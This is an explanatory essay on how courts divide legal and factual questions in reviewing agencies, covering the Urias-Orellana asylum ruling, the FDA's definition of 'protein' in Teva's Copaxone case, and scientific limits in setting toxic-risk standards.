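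Scholars soon noticed that the Court did not always defer on such questions. Kenneth Culp Davis wrote in 1951 that all one could say confidently about the coal case's doctrine was that "sometimes the Supreme Court applies it and sometimes it does not". Four years later Bernard Schwartz found an "embarrassingly large number" of decisions that ignored it. In one, from 1944, the Price Administrator had taken a view on whether a warehouse was a "public utility" exempt from wartime price controls. The question looked much like those about newsboys and coal producers, but the Court declined to defer, partly because the Administrator's view had not yet become established practice.

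When the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*, Justice Kagan cited the coal and newsboys cases as evidence that judges deferred to agencies on statutes well before 1984. The majority answered that these were exceptions for "factbound" determinations, in which applying a term was closely bound up with finding the facts. It pointed out that the justices in the coal case had worked out for themselves what "other disposal" of coal meant, and that those in the newsboys case had reserved questions of statutory interpretation for the courts. The majority described both opinions accurately, but its explanation of why the coal case belonged in the exception is less convincing, because the facts were agreed before the official applied the word.

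### Death threats in El Salvador

An asylum case, *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi*, put the issue before the U.S. Supreme Court again in 2025. According to the official question in the case, a person on American soil is generally eligible for asylum if they have a "well-founded fear of persecution" because of their race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership in a particular social group. Someone who has already suffered persecution is presumed to qualify.

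Douglas Humberto Urias-Orellana fled El Salvador with his wife and child in 2021. According to Dallas in *Court unanimously sides with government in immigration dispute*, Urias-Orellana said that a hit man had shot two of his half-brothers and was pursuing the family. Men working with the hit man repeatedly demanded money from him and once beat him. Valdez (2026) adds in *Unanimous Supreme Court Deals Yet Another Blow to Noncitizens' Access to Judicial Review* that the family moved within El Salvador several times, and that the men who had threatened to kill them found them each time.

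An immigration judge, a Justice Department employee, believed this testimony but ruled that the events it described did not amount to persecution. The federal appeals court in Boston, whose precedents governed the case, counts death threats as past persecution only if they are "so menacing as to cause significant actual suffering or harm". The judge also thought the family could avoid danger, since it had escaped the threat after many of its moves and the threat returned only when Urias-Orellana went back to his hometown or nearby. The Board of Immigration Appeals, part of the same department, agreed. The appeals court, which asked only whether the evidence compelled the opposite conclusion, also agreed.

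Federal appeals courts disagreed about how to review such a ruling. According to Valdez, six decided afresh whether undisputed facts amounted to persecution, and five deferred to the agency under the substantial-evidence standard. On March 4, 2026, the Supreme Court unanimously sided with the five. An applicant who loses before the Board can now win in court only if every reasonable adjudicator would have had to find persecution.

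The justices based this on section 1252(b)(4)(B) of the immigration statute, which makes the agency's "findings of fact" binding on a court unless the evidence would force any reasonable adjudicator to disagree. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's opinion applied that standard to the whole persecution determination. Valdez reads the opinion as treating the question as strictly factual. But a passage quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Expanded Deference, Diminished Review, Relief Restricted* (2026) describes the determination as one that "turns on more than just the facts". It then concludes from the statute's history that Congress wanted courts to defer on all of it, including the application of the law.

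In *INS v. Elias-Zacarias* (1992), the Court had required an asylum applicant to show evidence so strong that "no reasonable factfinder could fail to find" the necessary fear of persecution. Jackson concluded that Congress wrote this standard into law when it amended the statute in 1996. She also argued, as García Hernández describes in *Supreme Court asylum decision burdens already overworked DOJ*, that the 1996 amendments as a group tended to restrict court review of immigration decisions. She wrote that the family's lawyers had missed this broader pattern by looking at "the metaphorical trees."

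Valdez objects that the 1992 case was about why guerrillas had threatened a man, and a person's motive is an ordinary fact. Nobody had to decide how severe mistreatment must be to count as persecution. This is a fair criticism of the precedent, although the language Jackson quoted is broad enough to cover severity. The argument from the 1996 amendments does not depend on the 1992 case, but it is less specific, because Congress can restrict review in general without having considered who should apply the word "persecution".

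The family had argued that *Loper Bright* required fresh review. Jackson replied in a footnote, which the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court Declines To Address Lurking Loper Bright Question In Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* (2026) prints in full, that *Loper Bright* does not apply when a particular statute requires deferential review or delegates authority to the agency. The footnote leaves open how clearly a statute must do either, and how judges should review a mixed question when the statute does neither. A labor board or benefits office whose statute has no such clause may therefore still face the argument that applying a legal word is a question of law.

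Andrew Arthur of the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors stricter immigration limits, welcomed the decision. He wrote in *Unanimous SCOTUS Opinion Streamlines Review of Asylum Decisions* (2026) that it would speed up review and restrain "activist federal judges".

### Finding, stating, applying

Deciding a case like this involves three separate acts. The first is finding what happened, for instance that men threatened to kill the family and once beat the father. The second is stating the rule, such as the Boston court's requirement that threats cause significant actual suffering. The third is applying the rule to the findings. Henry Monaghan, a constitutional scholar, distinguished these acts in *Constitutional Fact Review* (1985) and noted that the third often involves working out in more detail what the rule means for the situation at hand.

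The third act is hard to classify because it uses the results of the other two and can also change the rule. Suppose, to simplify, that the rule defines persecution only as serious harm. A court then holds that three death threats without an injury fall short. The next judge who hears about three death threats has a more detailed rule, although Congress has not changed the statute. If another court holds that three threats and a broken arm are enough, the rule gains another detail. The Boston court's wording about menacing threats also came from earlier decisions about particular people. After enough such decisions, most of what "persecution" means in practice will have come from applying it.

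Some applications of a legal word are no useful guide to the next case, and treating them as rules can do harm. In a 1927 Supreme Court case about a driver killed at a railroad crossing, Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is coming must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in a similar case, Justice Benjamin Cardozo pointed out that getting out may be useless or dangerous, since a train can arrive while the driver walks back to the car. The Court limited Holmes's rule and returned such questions to juries.

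The standard of review affects who can extend a rule in this way. When an appeals court decides for itself that certain threats amount to persecution, immigration judges in its region must follow that decision. When it holds only that a reasonable judge could have denied asylum, another could still have granted it on the same facts. Unless the Board then extends the rule in a published decision, similar applicants get different answers. Scholars quoted by The Regulatory Review call this inconsistency "refugee roulette", and argued to the Supreme Court that judicial oversight had kept asylum decisions somewhat more consistent.

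### Mostly legal or mostly factual work

The Supreme Court's main test for mixed questions comes from a bankruptcy case, *U.S. Bank v. Village at Lakeridge* (2018). A bankrupt company needed at least one creditor to approve its plan for paying its debts, and an insider's vote would not count. The company's owner held a claim of $2.76 million against it. A member of the owner's board sold that claim for $5,000 to a retired surgeon, with whom she was in a romantic relationship, and he voted for the plan. U.S. Bank argued that he was therefore an insider. The bankruptcy judge found that the two had dealt with each other as strangers would, and the Supreme Court had to decide how closely an appeals court should review that conclusion.

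Justice Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court that how an appeals court should review a mixed question depends on whether answering it involves primarily legal or primarily factual work. Appeals courts should decide the question afresh when it requires developing a broad legal standard that will guide later cases. They should defer to the lower court when it requires weighing evidence, assessing witnesses and dealing with details that will probably never recur in the same combination. Whether a surgeon and his partner had bargained like strangers was about as factual as a mixed question can be.

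The Court developed this test for judges reviewing other judges, but it can be tried on the two agency cases. In the newsboys case, choosing between the common-law test and the Board's test was purely legal work, and the justices did it themselves. Applying the chosen test was closer to factual work. The Board had to weigh credit terms, supervision, earnings and the trade in corners, and a ruling on those facts would help only a little in deciding cases about musicians or insurance agents. But the application could also be seen as legal work, since the Court described the issue as how much of the region between employment and independent business the Act included, which sounds like a question about the statute. On balance, the Kagan test seems to support the deference the Board received.

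The asylum case fits the factual category less well. The immigration judge had believed the testimony, so no one still had to assess a witness or resolve conflicting evidence. The question of whether repeated death threats can be persecution when the applicant suffered little physical injury also comes up often, and an answer would guide other judges. Only some details, such as how easily this family could hide from these men, were specific to the case. If the statute had been silent, the test would probably have favored fresh review of the general question about threats, and perhaps deference on the rest. The Court did not need to separate the general question from the details because it held that the statute covered the entire determination.

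### One section, two labels

Six years before the asylum ruling, the Court reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about another part of the same section of immigration law. Section 1252(a)(2) bars courts from reviewing the deportation of people who have committed certain crimes, except for constitutional claims and "questions of law". In *Guerrero-Lasprilla v. Barr* (2020), two men with drug convictions had asked the agency to reopen their cases long after the deadline. The agency ruled that they had not been diligent enough to deserve an extension. The facts were undisputed, but the appeals court said it had no power to review the ruling because it considered diligence a factual matter. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that "questions of law" includes applying a legal standard to undisputed or established facts.

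So within section 1252, applying a legal standard to agreed facts is a "question of law" in one subsection and comes under the rule for "findings of fact" in another. The two conflict less than they seem to, because the first determines whether a court may hear the case at all and the second determines how closely the court reviews it. The Court read the first generously, partly because it presumes that Congress wants some judicial review of what agencies do. In *Wilkinson v. Garland* (2024), the Court explicitly combined the two ideas, holding that whether deportation would cause a family "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" is a question of law for the purpose of getting into court, but one so dependent on facts that review should be deferential.

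In *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to veterans' disability benefits. Claimants get the benefit of the doubt when the evidence for and against them is in "approximate balance". Two veterans with claims about post-traumatic stress disorder said that the Department of Veterans Affairs had misapplied this rule, and they wanted the specialist court that hears veterans' appeals to decide afresh whether the evidence was balanced. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that weighing the evidence is factual, and that judging whether it is roughly balanced is at most a mixed question that is mostly factual. The specialist court therefore had to accept the department's view unless it was clearly wrong.

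The veterans' case differs from *Guerrero-Lasprilla* in the work involved as well as the statute's purpose. Deciding whether the evidence is balanced requires going through conflicting medical reports. In *Guerrero-Lasprilla*, the dates and events were fixed, and the remaining question was whether they amounted to diligence. Justice Jackson dissented in *Bufkin* and would have treated the balance of evidence as a legal question for fresh review. A year later she wrote the unanimous asylum opinion, which gave deference to the application of law to undisputed facts. She may simply have read the two statutes differently. But if the nature of a question determined whether it was legal or factual, it would be odd to treat the balance of evidence as legal and the asylum question as factual, when the facts were undisputed only in the asylum case.

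### Competence or a label for the result?

Some judges and lawyers treat the distinction between law and fact as a rough guide to who is better at deciding which questions. A judge who hears witnesses can tell more about them than one who reads a transcript, and an agency that handles thousands of cases learns from situations that a court sees only occasionally. Appeals courts, which sit in panels and publish precedents, are better at keeping a rule consistent. The Board's knowledge of labor relations and Kagan's test both fit this account. The asylum argument seems to have appealed to the justices partly for this reason. Law360's *Douglas Humberto Urias-Orellana, et al., Petitioners v. Pamela Bondi, Attorney General* reports that at the hearing in December 2025 they showed little interest in letting courts routinely second-guess agency expertise.

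Others think that courts first decide who should have the last word and then call the question law or fact accordingly. Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argued in *The Myth of the Law-Fact Distinction* (2003) that law and fact do not differ in kind, and that the labels serve practical purposes such as dividing work between judge and jury. The Supreme Court came close to agreeing in *Miller v. Fenton* (1985), a case about whether a confession was voluntary, when it acknowledged that the distinction sometimes depends on which judicial actor is "better positioned" to decide. This supports both sides, because the label then follows from a choice about who should decide, but competence can be a reason for that choice.

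The Board of Immigration Appeals reviews immigration judges and is itself reviewed by courts, so its practice helps test whether experience is the reason for deference. In *Matter of G-L-C-*, decided two months after the asylum ruling, the Board considered a judge's decision to protect a transgender woman from Jamaica who feared torture. The Regulatory Review quotes the Board's standard, under which it accepted the judge's findings about what was likely to happen to her unless they were clearly wrong, but decided afresh whether that treatment would be torture. The Board then ruled for the government. If an immigration judge's experience were the reason for deference on such questions, the Board should have deferred too, since it also worked from a written record. It treated the application of the legal word as law because it has authority over immigration judges, whereas a court reviewing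 the agency's application of "persecution" must defer because Congress has limited the court's authority.

The competence argument has another weakness in asylum cases because judges need time to use their expertise. García Hernández reports almost 2.5 million asylum cases pending in September 2025. There were 634 immigration judges that fiscal year, or roughly 3,900 of those cases per judge, and by early 2026 there were only 557. The Justice Department had also cut the permanent members of the Board from 28 to 15. Successive administrations have told these officials which cases to set aside or dismiss, sometimes without a hearing. A judge with that caseload has less chance to use whatever experience the job provides, and the legal standard is the same however little time the judge had. This doesn't prove that an appeals court would judge persecution better.

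Experience can also help with the technical part of the persecution question, but not with the value part. An immigration judge who has heard hundreds of Salvadoran claims may know how often such threats end in murder, whether moving to another city usually works, and how this family's ordeal compares with others. The judge may well know more about these technical matters than an appeals court. But how much danger and suffering a person must endure before the United States should offer protection is a value question. The statute gives the immigration agency wide latitude to answer it. That is a good legal reason for a court to accept the agency's answer, but it does not make the answer an expert finding.

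## What counts as a protein: technical words in statutes

Most people have some idea of what "employee" or "persecution" means, so a judge can form a view without special training. Other statutes use scientific words, and experts seem to have a much better claim to say what those words cover. Justice Kagan's first example in her dissent from the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision was "protein". Congress had put protein medicines under a different statute from most drugs, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to say when a chain of amino acids is a protein. Its answer began with "alpha amino acid polymer", a term Kagan joked that judges would first have to ask about. She didn't know many judges who would feel confident deciding what counts as a protein.

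### A medicine with a trillion different chains

Amino acids are small molecules that can join end to end. In an "alpha" amino acid, the two parts that form the links are attached to the same carbon atom. A polymer is a large molecule made of many linked units. Living cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, and for each protein, a gene sets their order. That sequence largely determines how the chain folds, and the folded shape determines what the protein does in the body. Chemists usually call shorter, simpler chains peptides.

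The drug company Teva makes Copaxone, an injection that reduces relapses in people with multiple sclerosis. Its active ingredient, glatiramer acetate, consists of chains of four kinds of amino acid, and no gene or other template fixes their order. Teva lets the four react with each other and then breaks the resulting chains into shorter ones. The more reactive amino acids tend to join early, so some short stretches recur from batch to batch, but whole chains almost never do. A chain of 40 amino acids of four kinds can be ordered in about a trillion trillion ways. Teva estimated that Copaxone probably contained more than a trillion different chains.

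The FDA approved Copaxone in 1996 as a "drug" under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Under that statute, a competitor can sell a generic version if it shows, among other things, that its active ingredient is the same. Vaccines, blood products and other "biological products" come under the Public Health Service Act. Under that act, a competitor's version, called a biosimilar, need only be "highly similar" to the original, with no clinically meaningful differences. In 2010 Congress added "protein" to the list of biological products, with an exception for "any chemically synthesized polypeptide". It deleted the exception in December 2019. Medicines that now counted as biological products were to move to the Public Health Service Act on March 23, 2020. The FDA moved 96 approvals that day but left Copaxone where it was, and its maker, Teva, sued the next day.

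Teva wanted the move because it would make it harder for pharmacists to replace Copaxone with a generic. Every state allows pharmacists to fill a prescription for a brand-name drug with an approved generic unless the doctor has ruled it out, and some states require it. For a biological product, most states allow a switch only after the FDA has found the two versions interchangeable, which is harder to show than similarity. A few places don't allow it at all. The FDA had approved the first generic version of Copaxone in 2015. According to the Center for Biosimilars, a trade news site, North American sales of Copaxone fell from $356 million in the last quarter of 2018 to $264 million a year later, largely because of generics. Teva counted at least 3,925 prescriptions in April and May 2020 that named Copaxone but let pharmacists dispense a competitor's product.

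### The definition in court

The FDA defined "protein" in a 2020 rule, *Definition of the Term "Biological Product"*. To be a protein, a chain of alpha amino acids must have a "specific, defined sequence" and be "greater than 40 amino acids in size". A working group had developed this definition by 2011 from textbooks, scientific dictionaries and comments from industry. The FDA then published it repeatedly for comment, and Teva never objected.

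Teva argued at first that Copaxone met the definition. Its chains averaged 40 to 100 amino acids in length, as FDA Law Blog's *Not So Smooth of a "Transition"* reports, and Teva said that the recurring short stretches made the sequence specific enough. This argument was awkward for Teva because it had filed eight petitions against generic versions between 2008 and 2015, stressing how variable Copaxone was to argue that nobody could prove a copy was the same. The FDA replied that the recurring stretches were short and that the whole chains differed from one another.

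Teva also complained of a double standard. The FDA had accepted Vitrase, a mixture of enzymes from animal tissue, as a protein product, although scientists had not fully worked out the enzymes' sequences. The FDA explained that a gene determines each enzyme's sequence, whether or not anyone knows the sequence yet. Batches of Vitrase differ in which enzymes they contain, but each enzyme always has the same sequence.

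Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided the case, *Teva Pharmaceuticals USA, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration*, in December 2020. *Chevron* still applied, so she first asked whether the statute clearly answered the question. Teva and the FDA both said that it did, but they disagreed about the answer. Howell thought the everyday meaning of "protein" was of little use, so she looked for the scientific one. Many of the definitions in the FDA's files described a protein as having a characteristic sequence. Others left this out, but none rejected it. Teva's best textual argument was that Congress, by deleting the exception for synthetic polypeptides, had forbidden any distinction between natural and synthetic proteins. Howell answered that the sequence requirement drew no such distinction because it applied to both. The FDA had classified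 at least three synthetic products as proteins.

Since the statute neither required nor ruled out a fixed sequence, Howell asked only whether the FDA's reading was reasonable. She found that it fell "within the range of scientifically accepted meanings" and upheld it, along with the agency's finding that Copaxone didn't qualify as a protein.

The statute also covers any product "analogous" to those on the list, and Teva's last argument was that this meant products with a similar effect on the immune system. The FDA maintained that a chain without a specific sequence could not be analogous to a protein either. Howell pointed out that proteins do many jobs in the body, some unrelated to immunity. She accepted the FDA's reading as reasonable, though "not well-defined or well-explained" beyond the point at issue.

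### What chemists can and cannot settle

The FDA's expertise counted most in describing what Copaxone contains. Chemists can measure how much its chains vary, and can explain why the manufacturing process makes them vary and why Vitrase is different. A judge has to learn these facts from chemists, and no argument about the statute could change them.

Chemists know that the proteins they study have fixed sequences, but this could be true of all of them without being part of the definition of a protein. Nobody working with natural proteins needs to decide whether a chain with a variable sequence would still be one, which may be why textbooks differ on whether to require a fixed sequence. The FDA's survey of textbooks is evidence of how specialists use the word, and Howell could read the same definitions and notice that some lacked the requirement. Whether Congress adopted the stricter usage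 is a legal question.

The statute's purpose doesn't clearly settle the question either. The FDA thought that Congress had created the biosimilar route for complex medicines, for which sameness is a poor test. It used this to justify a minimum size, since longer chains tend to be more complex. But a mixture of a trillion different chains is surely complex too, so the same purpose gives Teva some support. The FDA could reply that it had already worked out how to test whether a generic matched Copaxone, so it didn't need the other route. Weighing these arguments requires deciding what Congress was trying to achieve, and knowing more chemistry doesn't help much with that.

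The number 40 comes from neither chemistry nor the statute. The FDA conceded that there may be no clear scientific consensus on any particular number. It cited two articles about the same chain of 11 amino acids, one calling it a protein and the other a peptide. The number has some scientific support, because chains longer than 40 amino acids show at least some of the features people associate with proteins, and one textbook describes protein chains as ranging from about 40 to more than 4,000 amino acids. But a limit of 35 or 50 might have been just as defensible.

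The FDA had practical reasons for using a number at all. It considered using folding as the test, but many peptides fold a little, and someone would have had to decide how much folding was enough. It rejected a test based on the manufacturing method partly because companies might choose a worse method to get more favorable regulation. A fixed number would spare the agency and companies many individual decisions. The FDA valued that saving at about $395,000 a year, against about $15,000 for the time people would spend reading the rule. These reasons are sensible, but they concern the cost of running a regulatory system and belong to the value component.

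The method of counting amino acids also matters. Insulin consists of two chains, one of 21 amino acids and one of 30, and neither is long enough alone to count as a protein. The FDA adds chains together if they are joined as they are in nature, so insulin has 51 amino acids and counts as a protein. This rule makes good chemical sense because the two chains form a single molecule. It also brought insulin under the statute that allows biosimilars, which one commenter welcomed.

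### Squirrels, hospital wages and the Grand Canyon

Kagan's other examples contain the same components in different proportions. In *The Gray Area*, the Harvard law professor Matthew Stephenson (2026) goes back to the court decisions behind them.

The Endangered Species Act protects whole species and any "distinct population segment" of a vertebrate species. The Fish and Wildlife Service counts a population as distinct only if it is both separate from the rest of its species and significant to it. Conservation groups asked the agency to protect the western gray squirrels of Washington State. It refused because it did not consider them significant, even if they were separate. Biologists can say where the squirrels live, how many there are and how their genes differ from those of other populations. But the groups mainly argued that "distinct" means only "separate", and biologists have no special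 insight into that question. The case was therefore mainly about law, although Kagan chose it to illustrate scientific expertise. If significance does count, someone must also decide how much losing one local population would matter, which is partly a value question.

In the Medicare case, the appeals court derived two limits on a hospital's "geographic area" from the purpose of adjusting payments for local wages. An area had to be small enough to reflect real differences in wages, and large enough to contain several hospitals, so that no hospital simply got its own costs back. Many maps would satisfy both limits. The health department adopted the metropolitan areas that the government's budget office already used for other purposes, and admitted that they did not match local labor markets perfectly. Economists could have estimated how poor the match was, but the choice of map was mainly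 a question of values, because it required deciding how much accuracy to give up for a ready-made map and which hospitals should lose by it.

The value component is even more prominent at the Grand Canyon, where Congress ordered a "substantial restoration of the natural quiet". The National Park Service took this to mean that at least half of the park should be free of audible aircraft noise for at least 75 percent of the day. It counted noise as audible if it raised the background level by three decibels, which it described as the smallest change the human ear can detect. Of these numbers, only the three-decibel threshold comes from the study of hearing. Air tour companies wanted the agencies to rely instead on visitor surveys, in which 34 percent of visitors had heard aircraft but only 5 percent had found them annoying. Choosing between decibels and annoyance is partly a legal question,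 because it depends on whether "quiet" means an absence of sound or an absence of disturbance. With either measure, someone has to decide how much peace hikers should get at the expense of people who want to see the canyon from the air.

### Three ways to divide the work

Judges must now separate these components even after finding a statute ambiguous, which they didn't have to do under *Chevron*. The asylum ruling of March 2026 relied on a particular clause of the immigration statute, so it is of little help to them in interpreting "protein" or "natural quiet".

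Stephenson proposes a rule based on the coal and newsboys cases of the 1940s. Courts should choose between discrete readings of a statute, such as whether "distinct" means only separate or also notable, even if the choice is hard. When a statute tells an agency to apply an imprecise word to particular cases, courts should presume that Congress let the agency draw any reasonable line.

Bressman (2024), in *The Ordinary Questions Doctrine*, starts from the restraint that judges already practice when they review policy decisions. A judge should hesitate to call a question legal if answering it would mean second-guessing any of four things:

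- the data, studies or methods that the agency used
- facts that it found through its experience of running the program
- a discretionary factor that it considered relevant
- its choice among policy options

For example, Bressman would not have judges decide whether a nasal spray for opioid overdoses is "safe" to sell without a prescription. But suppose a workers' compensation law mentions "employees and independent contractors" in several provisions and only "employees" in another. It may be quite unclear whether that provision covers contractors, but a court can decide because none of the four signs is present.

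Jeffrey Pojanowski, another law professor, would divide questions between courts and agencies by the kind of argument needed to settle them. Under his proposal, as Bressman quotes it, courts should resolve questions that are unclear "from the perspective of traditional lawyerly argument". If the answer depends on facts about the world, technical expertise, or judgments about priorities and likely outcomes, the agency should decide, and courts should review its answer as policy.

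In the protein case, all three proposals would probably leave the length limit to the FDA. Stephenson discusses the limit directly and calls it exactly the sort of line that Congress leaves to an agency. At least two of Bressman's signs are also present, since the FDA relied on scientific literature and chose among several options. Under Pojanowski's proposal, setting the limit would be a judgment about priorities. All three also seem to let the FDA decide whether Copaxone's recurring stretches are regular enough to count as a specific sequence, if the law requires one.

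They disagree about whether the law does require one, the question that mattered most to Teva. Stephenson treats this as a yes-or-no question of law. A court could give the FDA's view considerable weight because the agency had consulted scientists so widely, but the court would have to choose the better reading itself. Bressman's signs favor the FDA, which had reached its answer through a working group and a survey of the literature. A judge who rejected that answer would come close to redoing a scientific assessment. Pojanowski's test seems to split the question into a legal part, what Congress achieved by deleting the exception, and a part that looks like a matter of technical expertise, whether a fixed sequence is essential to a protein. If the legal arguments are inconclusive, as Howell found, this test would probably favor the FDA too.

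The FDA's position would be weaker on "analogous". Stephenson would have a court decide whether the word refers to chemical makeup, to effects on the immune system or to similarity in general. The FDA would then judge how similar a particular product is. Under Pojanowski's test, a court would probably also choose the meaning, because the parties argued mostly from the other items on the list, a 1968 court decision and Congress's reaction to it. The result under Bressman's test is less certain, because the FDA had chosen among options but had never issued a general definition of "analogous" for proteins and had explained its reading only briefly.

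Bressman's test has a weakness that Stephenson's avoids. An agency can produce data about almost anything, including a question the statute already settles. The fisheries agency had estimated what observers would cost herring boats per day, but those figures were irrelevant to whether Congress had authorized it to make the owners pay. The test works only if judges ask whether the answer depends on the agency's research, not just whether the agency did some.

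### Words that hand over a choice

Words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" give an agency discretion more explicitly than "protein" does. Stephenson reads *Seven County*, the 2025 decision about the Utah railroad, as adding "significant" and "feasible" to these words, so that courts defer to the agency on whether a project meets those standards.

Statutory words like "feasible" and "significant" give the agency part of the value question along with the technical one. An engineer can estimate what it would cost to route a railroad around a wetland, but whether the detour is feasible also depends on how much expense is too much. A biologist can predict that a project will kill a tenth of the fish in a river, but someone must still decide whether that loss is significant.

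Stephenson prefers the result in the railroad case to the majority's reasoning, and finds it implausible that the choice of details is mostly a question of fact. The same objection applies to calling the significance of the Washington squirrels a fact. The squirrels' number, range and genes are facts, but deciding whether those facts make the population "distinct" means applying the law. A judge who calls this a question of fact can defer without explaining why Congress would have wanted that.

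It is harder to say whether "protein" belongs with these words. Someone could argue that only openly flexible terms delegate, and that "protein" looks like the name of a natural kind, with limits that don't depend on anyone's judgment. A judge would then have to decide alone whether a chain of 39 amino acids is long enough. Stephenson replies that a word can be precise in some respects and imprecise in others, and that "protein" is imprecise about length. A reader can't tell this from the statute and has to ask chemists whether there is a natural dividing point between peptides and proteins. If they had found one, the FDA would have had much less of a choice to make. Because they haven't, the expert evidence supports the agency's claim to choose.

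### Is every line a limit on power?

A company that dislikes the FDA's number could accept all of this and still ask a court to decide the case afresh. It would argue that the question is whether Congress gave the FDA power to treat a chain of 41 amino acids as a biological product, not where the line should be. Courts decide questions about the limits of an agency's power. Bressman admits that almost any question about a delegating word can be framed this way.

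In a 2024 case about the federal law on cleaning up hazardous waste, the Chamber of Commerce, a business group, argued that judges must decide for themselves what "may present substantial danger" means. The EPA replied that the best reading of the statute lets the agency decide which substances are hazardous.

Stephenson answers that judges have no legal means of finding such lines. If "natural quiet" has a single best meaning, fixed at enactment, then Congress set a maximum noise level in 1987, but the text doesn't specify it. A judge who announced a limit would be making policy, or would be following the agency while claiming to decide independently. But Stephenson also accepts that if Congress had let people sue air tour companies directly, judges would have had to decide how much noise is too much, as they do with "reasonable" behavior in other cases. Since judges can draw such lines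 when they must, the argument has to be that they shouldn't when Congress has given the job to someone else.

The hospital case suggests a more exact reply. The two limits on a "geographic area" restricted the department's power, so a map that broke either would have been unlawful. Choosing among the remaining maps raised no question of power. Similarly, a single amino acid is not a protein and a chain of 300 is long enough to be one, so the FDA would exceed its authority if it ignored either fact. Cutoffs of 41 and 45 amino acids both fall well inside that range. The company's argument therefore holds only near the ends of the range, although people may disagree about where the middle begins.

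That reply works for scales such as length and noise, but less well when people can describe the same issue either as a scale or as a choice between two readings. "Must a protein have a specific sequence?" sounds like a yes-or-no question. "How regular must the sequence be?" describes a scale from completely random to identical in every copy, with Copaxone somewhere in between. Stephenson deals with this by asking both questions in order, so that the FDA decides how regular the sequence must be only if a court has first held that the sequence matters. A company in Teva's position would then put most of its effort into the yes-or-no question, which a judge would have to answer largely by comparing definitions in chemistry textbooks.

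## Formaldehyde in drinking water: where science stops and policy choices begin

The FDA's rule that proteins start at 41 amino acids is one that no experiment could have established, because chemists have found no natural dividing line there. Questions about poisons seem different. Suppose a town's drinking water contains formaldehyde, a chemical in wood glues and plastics that can cause cancer at high exposures. Some fraction of the people who drink the water, possibly zero, will get cancer because of the formaldehyde. That fraction is a fact about their bodies, even if nobody knows it, so a toxicologist seems the right person to ask what concentration would cause cancer in one person in a million.

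Wagner (1995), in *The Science Charade in Toxic Risk Regulation*, uses that question to illustrate how agencies set limits. American statutes usually require an agency to prevent an "unreasonable risk" or to leave an "adequate margin of safety". Someone has to turn such words into a target like a one-in-a-million risk, and Wagner, a law professor, treats this as a single, open policy choice. Wagner then divides the task of finding the matching concentration, which sounds purely scientific, into six smaller questions, and scientists can fully answer only two of them.

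### Counting tumors

The best evidence about a suspected carcinogen usually comes from animals that received large doses. The first question is which of their tumors to count. In a hypothetical test of 50 rats, five develop malignant tumors and another five develop only benign ones. The risk at that dose is 10 percent if only malignant tumors count and 20 percent if both do. Scientists don't know how strongly a benign tumor in a rat indicates a cancer risk, so Wagner classes this as a policy choice.

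Biologists can still contribute to the decision about whether to count benign tumors. In guidelines issued in 1986, the EPA told its staff to count them unless they were of a kind that could not turn malignant. Latin reported in *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988) that the scientist who chaired the agency's guideline committee doubted that anyone had a persuasive reason for leaving benign tumors out.

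The second question is how many animals developed the tumors that count, and whether chance could explain the difference from unexposed animals. Scientists can settle this, because another laboratory can repeat the experiment and check the statistics. But someone first has to choose which animal to test, and that choice can affect the answer, since rats and mice develop different numbers of nasal tumors after similar doses of formaldehyde.

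### Six million rodents

People drink far less formaldehyde than laboratory animals receive, so the third question is what the high-dose results imply about low doses. Wagner quotes a calculation by another law professor, Thomas McGarity, of what it would take to test a low dose directly on animals. To show with 95 percent confidence that the dose causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to expose three million rodents to it and keep three million others for comparison, feeding all six million for 18 to 24 months.

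The figure of three million comes from a simple probability calculation. If the true risk is one in a million, the chance that *n* exposed animals all stay free of tumors is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5 percent only when *n* reaches about three million, so finding no tumors in a smaller group could easily be luck. This calculation applies only if unexposed animals never get the tumor. If one in a hundred got it anyway, one extra case in a million could not be distinguished from ordinary variation, and the experiment would need tens of billions of animals.

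The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972), in *Science and trans-science*, had already called such problems "trans-scientific", a term he applied to questions that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". In one of his examples, a dose of 30 roentgens of X-rays doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, 150 millirems, close to what regulators then allowed people to receive in a year, would raise the rate by half a percent. Weinberg calculated that testing this directly would take eight billion mice, or 195 million if the researchers accepted 60 percent confidence.

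Weinberg used the word "trans-science" for some quite different problems. They included the behavior of a particular individual, the choice of which branch of science to fund, and the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which nobody could measure without running, say, a thousand reactors for ten thousand years. A letter in the journal *Minerva*, also called *Science and Trans-Science*, objected that Weinberg had mixed questions that science can never answer with questions it can't answer yet.

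This objection affects who should decide. Choosing between physics and biology is a value question, and no discovery will show that the choice was mistaken. The effect of a little formaldehyde is still a technical question, because it has a true answer that a better understanding of cancer might one day reveal. But the town needs a limit now, so whoever sets it has to guess the effect and decide whether it would be worse to guess too high or too low.

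Weinberg thought that scientists' one special duty in such disputes was to make clear where the science ended. In the argument over low-level radiation, neither side had been willing to say that the question was unresolvable.

### One experiment, three safe doses

Agencies fill the gap with a dose-response model, a formula that gives the risk at every dose, including untested ones. Suppose a dose of 100 units causes cancer in 10 percent of animals. A linear model makes risk proportional to dose, which would be right if a single damaged cell could start a cancer. The risk is then 0.001 times the dose, so a dose of 0.001 units carries a risk of one in a million.

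A quadratic model makes risk proportional to the square of the dose, as it might be if a cell had to suffer two separate injuries. To give a 10 percent risk at a dose of 100, the risk must be 0.00001 times the dose squared. The risk is then one in a million when the dose squared is 0.1, which is a dose of about 0.32, or about 300 times the dose given by the linear model. In a threshold model, the body copes completely with doses up to some level, here 10, and the risk rises in a straight line above it.

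| Model | Risk at dose 100 | Risk at dose 50 | Dose with a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% | 5% | 0.001 |
| Quadratic | 10% | 2.5% | 0.32 |
| Threshold at 10 | 10% | 4.4% | just over 10 |

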